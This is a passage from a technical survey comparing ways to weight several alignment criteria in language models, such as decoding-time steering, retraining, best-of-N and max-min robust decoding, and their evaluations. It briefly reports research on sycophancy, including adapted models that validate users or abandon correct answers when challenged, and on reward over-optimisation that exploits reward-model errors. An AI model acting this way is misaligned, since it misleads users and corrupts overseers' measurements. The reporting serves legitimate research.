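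*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) argues that PARM can still confuse the features that criteria share with those that belong to only one. Its model computes one set of features for all users. It turns a short description of each criterion into a vector, averages these vectors using the user's weights, and uses the result to rescale and shift the shared features. During training, existing reward models label each pair of responses on each criterion and on the weighted combination. UniARM is therefore trained on examples of how a given weighting should settle a conflict between criteria, unlike reward models trained on one criterion at a time.

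With separate reward models, changing the weights changes the formula in a known way. Using a single model, as PARM and UniARM do, introduces a different approximation, because the model has to learn the effect of each weighting and generalise to weightings that training did not cover. These models are also harder to extend. Carleton and colleagues point out that adding a criterion to PARM means retraining the whole reward model. UniARM has the same limitation because its training loss covers a fixed list of criteria.

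### Choosing among complete responses

Best-of-N needs only ordinary reward models and ranks the N complete responses by the weighted sum of their rewards. It needs no token-level approximation because the reward models score finished text. If the user changes the weights, the system can rescore the same responses without generating new ones.

The main limitation is that the weights can only affect which of the sampled replies is chosen. If the reference policy gives the grieving user a spiritual reply 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of N replies is spiritual is $1 - 0.8^N$, or 59% for four replies and 97% for sixteen. If it gives one only 1% of the time, the chance for sixteen replies is just 15%, whatever weight the religious group has.

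The number of samples, $N$, replaces $\beta$ as the limit on how far the output can move from the reference policy. The KL divergence is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, a bound that Mudgal and colleagues use to compare best-of-N with other methods. The bound is 0.6 for four samples and 1.8 for sixteen, so the number of samples needed rises quickly as the steering gets stronger.

Best-of-N uses the weights only to rank the responses. If the choice is between a secular and a spiritual reply, any religious weight above 0.5 makes the spiritual reply win whenever it is in the sample. With sixteen samples, best-of-N returns the spiritual reply 97% of the time, whether the weight is 0.51 or 0.99. The KL-penalised policy responds more gradually to the same weights. Changing the weight affects best-of-N gradually only if there are many different replies to rank.

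Adding a criterion is easiest for methods that keep the criteria separate:

| Method | Trained beforehand | To add a criterion | Main approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective decoding | One language model per criterion | Train one more language model | Mixes predictions one token at a time |
| Rewarded soups | One language model per criterion, from a common start | Train one more language model | Averages parameters instead of predictions |
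| Controlled decoding | A reward model and a value function per criterion | Train one more of each | Values assume that the reference policy finishes the response |
| MAVIS | The same, with several rounds for each value function | Train one more of each | Values assume that the rest serves one criterion |
| GenARM | One token-level reward model per criterion | Train one more reward model | Mixes predictions one token at a time |
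| PARM and UniARM | One token-level reward model for all criteria | Retrain the shared model | As GenARM, and must generalise across weights |
| Best-of-N | One ordinary reward model per criterion | Train one more reward model | Sees only N responses |

Developers can often download a reward model for a common criterion such as helpfulness. For a criterion that matters to one particular group, they usually have to collect comparisons first, and most of these methods then take at least as long to extend as the table suggests.

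### Prompts and activation edits

The simplest way to steer a model is to tell it what to do, which requires no training. A user can write "be helpful but mainly be concise", but no formula connects "mainly" to a weight of 0.6 or 0.8. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, observe that models given several instructions may overemphasise some and overlook others. Activation edits add a vector to the model's internal activations while it writes, for example one that tends to make replies more formal. The developer can change the vector's length, but this is also not a weight in a sum of rewards, and doubling it need not double the effect. With either technique, someone has to test what trade-off each setting produces.

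Two methods use prompts to get closer to adjustable weights. Luo and colleagues run the same model several times, each time with an instruction for one criterion, and treat each run as if it were a model trained for that criterion. They use the product identity to multiply the predictions from these runs and from a run with all the instructions, adjusting the weights during writing to help criteria that are falling behind. *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses two prompts per criterion, one that encourages good responses and one that encourages bad ones, and favours tokens that are more likely under the first. A stronger model such as GPT-4 writes the prompts after seeing high- and low-scoring examples, so the method still needs a reward model for each criterion. It also departs from the product identity by adding the weighted probability ratios instead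 of multiplying their powers. In both methods a user can change the numerical weights, but the prompted model is not the optimal policy for any known reward, so a weight of 0.5 has no fixed meaning.

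## When the weights are known, does steering match training?

An operator who already knows the weights, say 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, can either train a model on that weighted reward or steer an existing one towards it. In theory, steering can at best match training, because both aim at the same closed-form policy, and no policy with the same KL divergence from the reference policy earns a higher weighted reward. A steered model can score higher than a trained one at equal KL only if the training run fell short of the optimum. Real training runs often do, and on pairs of criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness, steering now scores about as well as retraining. But most of that evidence comes from the same reward models that both methods optimise, and researchers rarely tuned the two methods equally.

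### How to read a Pareto front

Researchers usually run a method at several weightings and plot its average score on each criterion. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The outcomes that nothing dominates form the Pareto front, and a better method has a front that lies further out.

Hypervolume reduces a front to one number. With two criteria, it is the area between the front and a reference point that is worse than every outcome. Suppose a method produces outcomes of (1, 3) and (3, 1), and the reference point is (0, 0). The area is 5, and adding a compromise at (2, 2) raises it to 6, a gain of 20%. If the reference point is (−10, −10), the same compromise raises the area from 165 to 166, a gain of 0.6%. Comparing percentage gains in hypervolume therefore means little unless the reference point is the same.

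A front also doesn't show whether users get outcomes that match the weights they requested. A system could produce excellent outcomes but give a user who asked for a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness the outcome that suits a weight of 0.3. The mean inner product addresses this by multiplying each outcome's scores by the requested weights, summing the results, and averaging those sums over the weightings. Neither measure includes KL, so a method can improve on both by moving further from the reference policy.

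### Comparisons with retrained models

Shi and colleagues published an early comparison in 2024, using Llama-2 7B. They tested multi-objective decoding, which mixes the predictions of single-criterion models. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, it achieved 12.8% more reward than averaging the models' parameters. They also retrained a model for each weighting of two criteria. Decoding generally gave better trade-offs than these retrained models on Reddit summaries, but worse ones between harmlessness and humour. In a separate test with DPO models, decoding scored slightly below a retrained baseline on helpfulness and safety.

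The retrained models reused the settings for single-criterion training, so better tuning might have widened their lead. The team couldn't compare KL because greedy decoding produces one response rather than a distribution. Instead, they printed sample responses to show that the model had not drifted far.

Carleton and colleagues measured KL divergence for MAVIS, which steers with value functions. The table compares MAVIS with PPO models that were each trained for a single criterion. Each cell gives the average reward, with the KL in brackets, for three responses to each of 100 prompts.

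| Criterion | MAVIS, 7B | PPO, 7B | MAVIS, 13B | PPO, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.31 (18.6) | 2.10 (17.8) | 2.54 (24.1) | 2.45 (24.2) |
| Harmlessness | 2.66 (4.7) | 2.46 (4.2) | 2.77 (11.3) | 2.76 (11.4) |
| Humour | 2.38 (3.8) | 2.36 (10.4) | 2.47 (9.2) | 2.48 (12.1) |
| Summary quality | 1.75 (9.7) | 1.59 (7.9) | 1.63 (10.6) | 1.56 (10.2) |
| Faithfulness of summary | −0.35 (2.3) | −0.54 (3.9) | −0.30 (3.1) | −0.27 (5.7) |

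MAVIS earned more reward than the PPO model in eight of the ten comparisons. In four of those eight it also had the lower KL, so it clearly beat the PPO model. In the other four its KL was 3% to 23% higher, meaning it had moved further from the reference policy. For mixed weights, the team trained PPO models for each pair of criteria, varying the weights in steps of 0.2, on the 7B model only. MAVIS matched or exceeded the Pareto front of those PPO models.

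However, the methods were not tuned equally. Carleton and colleagues kept adding rounds of value-function training until MAVIS earned more reward than the baselines on the test prompts, at a similar or lower KL. The PPO models got one or two passes over 10,000 prompts. This shows that MAVIS can match an ordinary PPO run, but not that it would win with equal tuning. The 7B runs also used one KL target for all criteria, whereas the 13B runs used a separate target for each. MAVIS's lead on helpfulness fell from 0.21 at 7B to 0.09 at 13B, and its lead on harmlessness fell from 0.20 to 0.01. Better-tuned baselines may partly explain the smaller leads, although model size changed too.

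The reward models that scored these responses had also labelled the training data for the value functions. As a check, the team had another language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, choose between responses with helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally. It chose MAVIS over multi-objective decoding 56.5% of the time at 7B and 59.5% at 13B. Against a model fine-tuned to read the weights from its prompt, MAVIS won only 35.5% of comparisons at 7B but 62% at 13B. The fine-tuned model followed other weightings poorly, but that may not matter to an operator with one known weighting. The judge did not compare MAVIS with the PPO models trained for equal weights, the comparison that matters most here.

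In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) retrained a Llama-2 7B model for each of 11 or 21 weightings of the criteria, depending on the task. Their own method uses one frozen adapter per criterion and mixes the adapters while the model answers. A small network sets the proportions separately at each layer, based on the text so far. An evolutionary search produces a set of these networks, and the system picks one according to the user's weights.

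Retrained models had a higher average weighted reward than this method on one of three tasks, and no other approach did on any task. That task combined helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and Kong and colleagues attribute the gap to the frozen adapters, which limit what any mixture can achieve. On the helpfulness and safety task, the method matched retraining. They ran their method and rewarded soups with three seeds but everything else once, so how much the retrained models would vary between seeds is unknown. The same reward models guided the search and scored the results, though a language model judge's assessments agreed closely with theirs on the helpfulness and safety task. The metrics don't account for KL divergence.

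Kong and colleagues also tested whether a user's weights are the right proportions for averaging models. Choosing the best proportions for each prompt, instead of using the weights, raised the weighted reward by up to 13% on helpfulness and safety and up to 25% on summaries. Some of this gain is probably luck, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The gain was 6% even with all the weight on helpfulness, where the helpfulness model should already be nearly optimal. Still, an operator who knows the weights should tune the mixing proportions.

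### Comparisons among steering methods

Most recent papers compare steering methods only with each other, so they can't show whether steering matches training. But they show how much the results depend on who ran the experiment. Lin and colleagues, who developed PARM, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, both steered Alpaca-7B on the same safety dataset. Both scored helpfulness and harmlessness with the same two public reward models.

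Chen and colleagues' method, CAGE, treats each criterion as a player in a game. Each player chooses how much reward to offer for each possible next token. At equilibrium, the policy maximises the weighted reward minus a KL penalty that grows with the number of criteria and a further penalty for making any candidate token much rarer. Its optimum therefore differs slightly from that of the other methods.

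| Method | Hypervolume (Lin) | Mean inner product (Lin) | Hypervolume (Chen) | Mean inner product (Chen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.8 | 1.40 | – | – |
| Multi-objective decoding | 90.0 | 2.15 | 114.1 | 0.513 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 | 110.7 | 0.506 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 | 102.6 | 0.502 |
| CAGE | – | – | 261.3 | 0.795 |

The two teams' numbers are not on a common scale, but their rankings should still agree. Instead, the rankings are reversed. Of the three methods both teams tested, PARM has the highest hypervolume in its own paper and the lowest in the other, where multi-objective decoding has the highest. The teams used different numbers of prompts, sets of weights and limits on response length. Each table reports one figure per method, without the spread across seeds or the KL divergence.

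There are also reasons to discount CAGE's lead somewhat. The paper describes a hypervolume gain of more than 200%, but its figures imply gains of 129% over multi-objective decoding and 155% over PARM. Chen and colleagues used the public reward models both to assign the initial rewards and to score the responses, whereas PARM steers with its own reward model. On a three-criteria task with Llama-2 7B, CAGE's hypervolume was only 1.3% higher than GenARM's. In Lin and colleagues' version of that task, PARM's was 85% higher than GenARM's.

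When Carleton and colleagues reran PARM, they changed its sampling temperature and doubled the strength of its guidance. MAVIS earned 36% more reward than PARM when all the weight was on helpfulness and 22% more when it was all on harmlessness, without a higher KL. But at equal weights, the Qwen judge preferred MAVIS on 52% of 100 prompts, which is indistinguishable from chance.

*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) relied entirely on a separate judge, Qwen2.5-32B, for its evaluation. The system steers a 7B Qwen model by drafting seven continuations at each step and comparing them in pairs, using one adapter each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The judge rated quality, honesty and safety on 120 prompts at each of seven weightings, and the team combined the three ratings into a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. Swiss-Knife scored 0.797.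 The unsteered model came second with 0.750, ahead of best-of-N (0.742), rewarded soups (0.708) and multi-objective decoding (0.474), which refused two thirds of the prompts. These baselines ran with their published default settings, so tuning might have helped them. Even so, their results were poor for methods that look strong when reward models do the scoring.

Swiss-Knife's result is weak evidence about steering with known weights, because its responses barely changed with the weights. The correlation between a criterion's weight and its score was 0.21, which was not statistically significant. Honesty scored lower with all the weight on it (0.649) than with half (0.694). The harmonic mean also rewards balance, whatever weights the user chose. With all the weight on harmlessness, rewarded soups scored 0.998 for safety and 0.408 for quality. The harmonic mean penalises this heavily, although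 it is roughly what a user who chose those weights would want.

An ablation by Karmakar and colleagues is useful for any operator who sets weights by hand. The honesty adapter's scores varied only about a sixth as much as the harmlessness adapter's, so without rescaling, equal weights would have given honesty about 9% of the influence instead of a third. Switching the rescaling off lowered the honesty score from 0.660 to 0.414.

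### Training and prompting for groups of people

All of these experiments weight criteria. The closest comparison for groups is Zhao and colleagues' study of sycophancy in models adapted to 13 US demographic groups. It uses the simplest known weighting, with all the weight on one group. The study tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and steered them with a one-line persona in the prompt that named the group. Both training methods used survey answers to produce an adapter for each group. One was supervised fine-tuning on the group's most common answers, and the other was DPO on pairs that set those answers against others.

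The best test of fit uses held-out questions whose most common answer differs between groups. The table shows how often the model favoured the answer of the group it was adapted to and how often it favoured another group's.

| Method | Own group's answer | Another group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Persona prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.7% | 30.3% |
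| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

The persona prompt had almost no effect on fit. DPO had the largest effect, and in 83% of the 52 combinations of model and group, it improved overall fit more than supervised fine-tuning did.

The team then looked for side effects on seven measures of sycophancy. Three measure how much a reply validates users whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, how far it accepts their account, and how indirect it is. The other four use factual questions. Two of these measure how accuracy changes when the user hints at an answer. The last two measure how often the model abandons a correct answer after the user asks whether it is sure, and how much accuracy it loses overall.

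Supervised fine-tuning changed the style of replies most. All 52 versions became less indirect, by more than a point on a five-point scale, and nearly all became more accepting of the user's account. DPO stayed close to the original model on both of these measures and on validation, though models adapted to Democrats generally became more validating and those adapted to Republicans less so. Adapting to Democrats also made all four models less likely to abandon correct answers when challenged, while adapting to Republicans brought no such improvement. The persona prompt changed behaviour even though it barely improved fit. Averaging the seven measures hid a shift of more than a standard deviation in 16 of the persona prompt's 52 versions and in 9 of DPO's.

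The comparison is unfair to steering because the prompt contained only a label, while each adapter learned from between 13,500 and 28,170 preference pairs. A prompt with sample survey answers or a decoder guided by a reward model trained on the same pairs might have done better. Zhao and colleagues trained each adapter only once, and they measured fit to each group's most common answer, not to the range of opinion within the group. The study does show that naming a group is a poor substitute for data from its members. It doesn't test a mixture, such as 60% of the weight on one group and 40% on another.

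If an operator knows the weights and expects them to stay the same, training for them is the safer choice. Steering has no theoretical advantage in that case, and the comparisons in which it beat retrained models used unequal tuning or a single training run. An operator who already has good single-criterion models or value functions could still reasonably skip retraining for two familiar criteria. The operator should then test the steered model at the intended weights, using a judge that wasn't used to steer it.

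## Can a model be robust at inference time when the weights are unknown?

A system can apply the max-min rule to a model that was not trained for it. *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment* (Yoon, Bankes et al., 2024) does this with best-of-K, also called best-of-N. The system samples K responses, finds each response's lowest score across all criteria, and returns the response whose lowest score is highest. The "group" in the title is a group of reward models, one per criterion, but the same rule would work with one reward model per group of users.

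Suppose one reply scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, and another scores 0.4 and 0.6. Equal weights favour the first reply, by 0.55 to 0.50. The worst-criterion rule picks the second, because its lowest score is 0.4 and the first reply's is 0.2. This rule needs no weights, but the two scores must be on the same scale, as in max-min training.

This kind of robustness is for operators who don't know the weights. In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead use "robust" to describe serving a user whose weights are known but rare in the training data.

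### A game at every block

Best-of-K can choose only after the model has finished its responses. The blockwise method of Son and colleagues, Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), applies the rule while the model writes. For each block, it sets up a game, in which $V_g(z)$ is the value function for criterion $g$ after the model adds block $z$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w}\;\; \lambda \sum_g w_g\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[V_g(z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

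One player picks $\pi$, a policy over possible next blocks, to maximize this expression, and the other picks the weights to minimize it. The constant $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/\beta$, so a large $\lambda$ means a weak KL penalty.

Searching over policies directly would be hopeless, because even a block of 16 tokens has an astronomical number of possible versions. But the expression is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, and for such games a classical theorem guarantees that the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference. The system can therefore fix the weights first and ask which policy is best against them. The answer is the usual closed form, with $\pi$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\lambda \sum_g w_g V_g}$. Substituting it back removes the policy from the problem:

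$$w^* = \arg\min_{w}\; \log\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{\lambda \sum_g w_g V_g(z)}\Big]$$

Only the weights remain, one number per criterion, and the function is convex, so small downhill steps lead to the minimum.

If the two replies above are candidate blocks that the reference policy is equally likely to write, and $\lambda$ is 10, the solution gives harmlessness a weight of 0.69. The matching policy picks the first block 22% of the time and the second 78%, which gives both criteria an expected value of 0.51. Son and colleagues prove that, in general, all criteria with a positive weight have the same expected value, and any criterion with zero weight has an expected value at least as high.

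The practical algorithm makes two approximations. It replaces the average over all possible blocks with K samples from the reference policy. It also takes the sample with the highest weighted value instead of drawing a block from the policy. In the example, that sample is always the second block. The calculation is so small that Son and colleagues measured no significant delay compared with using equal weights.

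The weights can change during a response because the values depend on the text so far. On one prompt from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests, RMOD put most of the weight on truthfulness for the first two blocks. Once the predicted value for truthfulness had improved, RMOD moved weight to safety, whose predicted value had stayed low.

The update rule printed in the paper doesn't quite solve the convex problem, because its derivation ignores the requirement that the weights sum to one. Even if the system rescales the weights after every step, they settle where each criterion's weight times its expected value is equal, rather than where the expected values are equal. In the example, harmlessness would get a weight of 0.59 instead of 0.69. Basing each step on how far a criterion's expected value lies above or below the weighted average corrects this.

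### What lambda does

According to Son and colleagues, a low $\lambda$ keeps the weights nearly equal, while a high $\lambda$ puts almost all the weight on the worst criterion. In their experiments with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10, RMOD behaved like decoding with equal weights at the low end. At the high end, it concentrated on harmlessness, the lower-scoring of the two criteria.

The exact game behaves differently. In the two-block example, harmlessness averages 0.4 under the reference policy and helpfulness averages 0.65. When $\lambda$ is 1, the KL penalty keeps the policy so close to the reference policy that harmlessness stays below helpfulness whatever the weights, so the solution puts all the weight on harmlessness. As $\lambda$ rises, the policy can favour the safer block, and the weight on harmlessness falls towards 0.56.

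A small $\lambda$ leaves the weights nearly equal, probably because the algorithm starts from equal weights and takes a limited number of steps, whose size grows with $\lambda$. An operator who changes the number of steps therefore also changes the effect of a given $\lambda$. The number of candidates and the block length, rather than $\lambda$, limit how far the output moves from the reference policy, because the algorithm no longer samples from the penalised policy.

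### Which scores the minimum covers

Two systems that both maximise the worst-off group's score can protect different things, depending on whether they compare average scores or scores on each prompt. Suppose group A values a model's answers to two prompts at 1 and 0, and group B values them at 0 and 1. Both groups average 0.5, so a rule that compares averages has nothing to correct, even though each answer is worth nothing to one of the groups.

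Group DRO and MaxMin-RLHF compare averages over many prompts. RMOD compares the criteria on each prompt separately, so it would favor a response that raises the lowest score on that prompt. This standard is stricter because the average of each prompt's lowest score can never exceed the lowest average for any single criterion.

A stricter rule can lower every group's average. If each prompt also had a compromise answer worth 0.4 to both groups, a per-prompt rule would choose it twice, and each group would average 0.4 instead of 0.5. People who ask both questions might reasonably prefer to take turns getting the better answer. But that doesn't help someone who asks only one question, and a grieving user who gets an alienating reply gains nothing from the good replies other religious users received. The case for a per-prompt minimum is also strong for harmlessness, because extra caution on a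 thousand recipes does not make up for one set of instructions for arson.

Training can also use the per-prompt minimum. Son and colleagues describe Maxmin-GRPO, a version of the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. For each prompt, it finds the criterion with the lowest average score and trains on that criterion's reward. Whether to take the minimum per prompt is therefore a separate choice from whether to apply it during training or at inference time.

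A still stricter standard sets a minimum score for each group on every response. Suppose three candidates are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) to the two groups, and the reference policy is equally likely to write each. RMOD then weights the groups equally, which gives the candidates weighted values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. It picks one of the first two, so one group gets 0 from that block. In the exact game, the policy would randomise between those two candidates and each group would do equally well in expectation, but a user sees only one draw. Best-of-K on the worst score would pick the third candidate. An operator who needs a minimum for every response should check the chosen candidate's lowest score, which RMOD's final step does not do.

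### How much does the robust rule add?

Son and colleagues tested RMOD on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, with prompts from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Two GPT-2 reward models provided the training signal for the value functions. GPT-4o then gave each response separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A method's worst-case win rate is the share of 1,024 prompts on which the lower of its two scores beat the lower of the two scores for Gemma's ordinary reply.

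The KL and reward figures below for the two decoding methods are for blocks of 16 tokens, with 16 candidates per block. The worst-case reward comes from the GPT-2 reward models.

| Method | Worst-case win rate | KL divergence | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% | at most 27.7 | 1.27 |
| Model distilled from RMOD | 57.9% | 8.5 | 1.00 |
| Decoding with equal weights | 57.6% | at most 28.1 | 1.12 |
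| GRPO training with equal weights | 54.6% | 336.1 | 0.78 |
| DPO training with equal weights | 52.8% | 0.6 | 0.39 |

Comparing RMOD with equal-weight decoding isolates the effect of the robust rule, because the two differ only in their weights and have almost the same KL bound. RMOD's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, is 1.5 points higher. With 1,024 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is also about 1.5 points, so this lead is weak evidence that the rule helped. RMOD's lead is clearer in the reward models' scores, 1.27 against 1.12, but its value functions were trained using those same reward models.

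RMOD's lead over the two trained models is larger, at 4.5 and 6.3 points. Most of this lead comes from decoding rather than robustness, since decoding with equal weights beat the same models by 3.0 and 4.8 points. DPO barely moved from the reference policy, while GRPO moved more than ten times as far as the bound for RMOD and still earned less reward, which suggests that GRPO needed a stronger KL penalty.

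A fairer comparison with DPO uses RMOD with only two candidates and blocks of 256 tokens, long enough for most of a response. In that setting, RMOD achieved a worst-case reward of 0.46 at a KL of at most 0.31, so it beat DPO on reward while staying closer to the reference policy. Son and colleagues report no GPT-4o win rate for that setting.

Shorter blocks allow much stronger steering because each response then involves more choices among candidates. Each choice among 16 candidates can add about 1.8 to the KL divergence, and a 240-token response contains 15 such choices when blocks are 16 tokens long. Win rates on this dataset rose as blocks shrank from 256 tokens to 16, but on UltraFeedback, 4-token blocks did worst, perhaps because the value functions cannot distinguish between such short fragments.

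The best-of-K results raise a question about what the win rate measures. Son and colleagues sampled complete responses and ranked them with the original reward models, which removes any error from the value functions. With 16 samples, the worst-case win rates were:

| Response chosen for | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness alone | 58.5% |
| Equal weights | 57.0% |
| The worst criterion | 52.6% |
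| Harmlessness alone | 51.1% |

Ignoring harmlessness altogether did almost as well as RMOD, and Yoon and colleagues' rule did worse than equal weights. Son and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, in which selecting hard for a high harmlessness score finds replies that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Another possibility is that the max-min rule protected the wrong criterion. It protects whichever one its own reward models score lowest, which tended to be harmlessness with the GPT-2 models. But Gemma's replies may already have been safe, in which case the judge's lower score would usually have been for helpfulness.

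Some of RMOD's advantage also seems to come from something other than robustness. When Son and colleagues removed the safety criterion from UltraFeedback, RMOD scored higher than equal-weight decoding on all four remaining criteria. That could not happen if equal-weight decoding found the replies with the highest average reward, as intended. The paper's sample responses show the same pattern. When asked for the ugliest part of its body, the model scored 1.88 on harmlessness and −0.35 on helpfulness with equal weights, and 1.41 and 1.15 with RMOD, so RMOD's reply has both a better worst score and a better average. Errors in the value functions, or choosing one block at a time, must lower equal-weight decoding's scores, and they apparently affect RMOD less.

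Son and colleagues distilled RMOD by fine-tuning Gemma on its responses to 16,000 prompts. The distilled model generates a single response in the ordinary way, without RMOD's decoding procedure, and its win rate is within the noise of RMOD's. Its worst-case reward is about a fifth lower, but it stays much closer to the reference policy. A max-min rule applied at inference time can therefore be trained into the parameters later, though this makes the model less flexible.

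The paper does not test whether robust decoding serves the worst-off group better than robust training methods such as group DRO. It describes one robust training method, Maxmin-GRPO, but its tables of win rates and KL give no result for it. Maxmin-GRPO also protects criteria on each prompt, not groups of users across prompts. Son and colleagues left out MaxMin-RLHF because it needs information about groups of users.

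### Adding more criteria

A max-min rule becomes harder to satisfy as the number of criteria grows. Son and colleagues prompted Gemma for one-sentence comments on everyday situations and scored how likely each comment was to support values such as autonomy, the right to life and justice. As they added values, RMOD's worst-case reward stayed above that of equal-weight decoding, but both methods' worst-case rewards had dropped by the time there were ten values.

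Part of the drop is mathematically unavoidable, because the lowest of ten scores for any comment cannot be higher than the lowest of the first two. When the team added the values in the opposite order, the worst-case reward was lower with just two values, so a few difficult values probably account for much of the decline.

A value on which every candidate scores low can also stop the other values from affecting the choice. The right to property, for example, has little to do with many situations, so every candidate comment may score about equally low on it. The exact solution would then put all the weight on property and ignore how the candidates differ on the other nine values. Robust training has the same problem with a group whose loss can fall no further. RMOD tends to stop while the weights are still fairly equal, which helps because the other values keep some influence.

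### Using disagreement in place of criteria

RMOD protects only the criteria that somebody put on the list. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, start from people's ratings of each reply and penalise replies on which the ratings differ. Their method samples a set of complete responses and chooses among them, with no retraining. If $n$ people give a reply the ratings $R_1, \dots, R_n$, its main score is

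$$V = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\, \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-\kappa R_i}\Big)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how heavily low ratings count. Suppose four people rate one reply 10, 10, 10 and 2, and all rate another reply 7. The first has the higher average, 8 against 7. With $\kappa$ at 0.1 it still wins, by 7.3 to 7. With $\kappa$ at 1 its score falls to 3.4, and the reply that nobody dislikes wins easily.

Zou and colleagues show that this score, $V$, equals the lowest average rating an adversary can produce by shifting weight between the raters, if moving away from equal weights incurs a KL penalty. With $\kappa$ at 0.1, the adversary raises the unhappy rater's weight from 25% to 43%. The effect resembles group DRO but doesn't require knowing which group the unhappy rater belongs to.

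The adversary could instead face a fixed limit on how far it can move the weights. Zou and colleagues measure the distance by the chi-squared divergence, which for $n$ raters is $n\sum_i (q_i - 1/n)^2$, where $q_i$ is the new weight on rater $i$. If the limit is $\rho$, the worst average is

$$\mu - \sqrt{\rho}\;\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the mean rating and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. For the divisive reply, a limit of 0.1 gives 8 − 0.32 × 3.46 = 6.9, just low enough for the other reply to win.

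The simple formula holds only when none of the adversary's weights would have to be negative. Otherwise, its scores are too low, and it can rank a reply above one that everyone rates higher. With $\rho$ at 1, ratings of 6, 6, 6 and 10 score 5.3, while four ratings of 6 score 6, because the penalty counts one person's high rating as a risk. The main score avoids this problem because it always rises when a rating rises.

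Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation also has a purely statistical justification. When only a few people have rated a reply, its average rating is uncertain, especially when they disagree. Zou and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true average in which the main penalty is proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A developer who only wants the reply with the best average should let the penalty shrink towards zero as more people give ratings, but one who wants to protect dissatisfied users should keep it, because collecting more ratings doesn't make those users more satisfied.

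The first formula can also combine several reward models, using their scores in place of the raters'. Zou and colleagues do this to guard against flaws in any one model, after putting the scores on a common scale. For a reply with scores of 0.9 and 0.2, a setting near zero weights the two scores about equally, a setting of 1 puts 67% of the weight on the lower score, and a setting of 5 puts 97% on it. An operator can therefore choose a balance between the average and the worst criterion by changing the setting directly, without depending on when the weight updates stop.

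Zou and colleagues tested their rules with human ratings of replies to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended prompts. One set of raters scored the replies for selection, and a different set evaluated the selected replies. The best version keeps every reply whose main score is within a small margin of the highest, then picks the one with the least disagreement. Compared with choosing the highest average, this raised the mean rating from 7.56 to 8.08 and cut the raters' average standard deviation from 0.67 to 0.55. On the worst-rated tenth of prompts, the mean rose from 6.73 to 7.62.

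The gains were largest where people disagreed most. In the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement, the new rule won 51 comparisons and lost 4, and the mean rating rose by 1.04, although another table in the paper gives this gain as 0.72. In the fifth with the least disagreement, 80 of 100 comparisons were ties and the mean rating rose by only 0.13.

The higher mean shows that some of the improvement came from avoiding replies whose scores were too high because of luck or reward model errors. If the system had known each reply's true average, no other rule could have achieved a higher mean than choosing the reply with the highest average. Avoiding overrated replies benefits everyone, not minorities specifically. The evaluation doesn't report ratings by group, so how much any particular group gained is unknown.

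The test also included a version of DPO designed to withstand mislabelled comparisons. Choosing among that model's replies by highest average gave a mean rating of 8.17, slightly above the best disagreement-aware rule applied to the original model. However, raters disagreed more about its replies (0.69 against 0.55), and its worst-rated tenth of prompts averaged 7.20 against 7.62. Robustness to wrong labels differs from robustness to conflicting groups, so this comparison doesn't settle which family of methods protects groups better either.

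A deployed chatbot rarely has several human ratings for each candidate reply. Zou and colleagues therefore use a proxy for human disagreement. The system rewrites each reply in several ways that preserve its style and measures how much a reward model's score varies. The proxy's correlation with human disagreement was 0.65, falling to 0.41 after they controlled for mean score and reply length. Of the 100 prompts people disagreed about most, 64 were also among the 100 with the highest proxy scores.

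That is good enough to flag prompts for human attention, as Zou and colleagues recommend. But the proxy measures how sensitive one reward model is to wording. If that model was trained on pooled feedback and consistently scores the secular reply to the grieving user higher, rewording the reply will not reveal that religious users object. Protecting them would require ratings from religious users or a reward model trained on such ratings.

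## What does each approach cost, and what does it guarantee?

Robust training requires compute once, while steering adds compute to every answer. Which approach uses less overall depends on how many weightings the operator wants to offer and how much text the model will write.

### Counting models

Suppose users can set the weights on three criteria in steps of 0.1, with the weights summing to 1. There are 66 possible settings, and retraining would require a separate model for each. Multi-objective decoding needs only the three models that put all the weight on one criterion, and it combines their predictions to serve the other 63 settings. With five criteria, retraining would require 1,001 models and multi-objective decoding would need five.

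A max-min rule needs only one policy, because the adversary chooses the weights. Steering's need for fewer models is therefore an advantage only if different users should get different weights. Even then, a developer can train one model that takes the weights in its prompt. Shi and colleagues list several methods of this kind, but note that such a model is not guaranteed to generalise to weightings not used in training.

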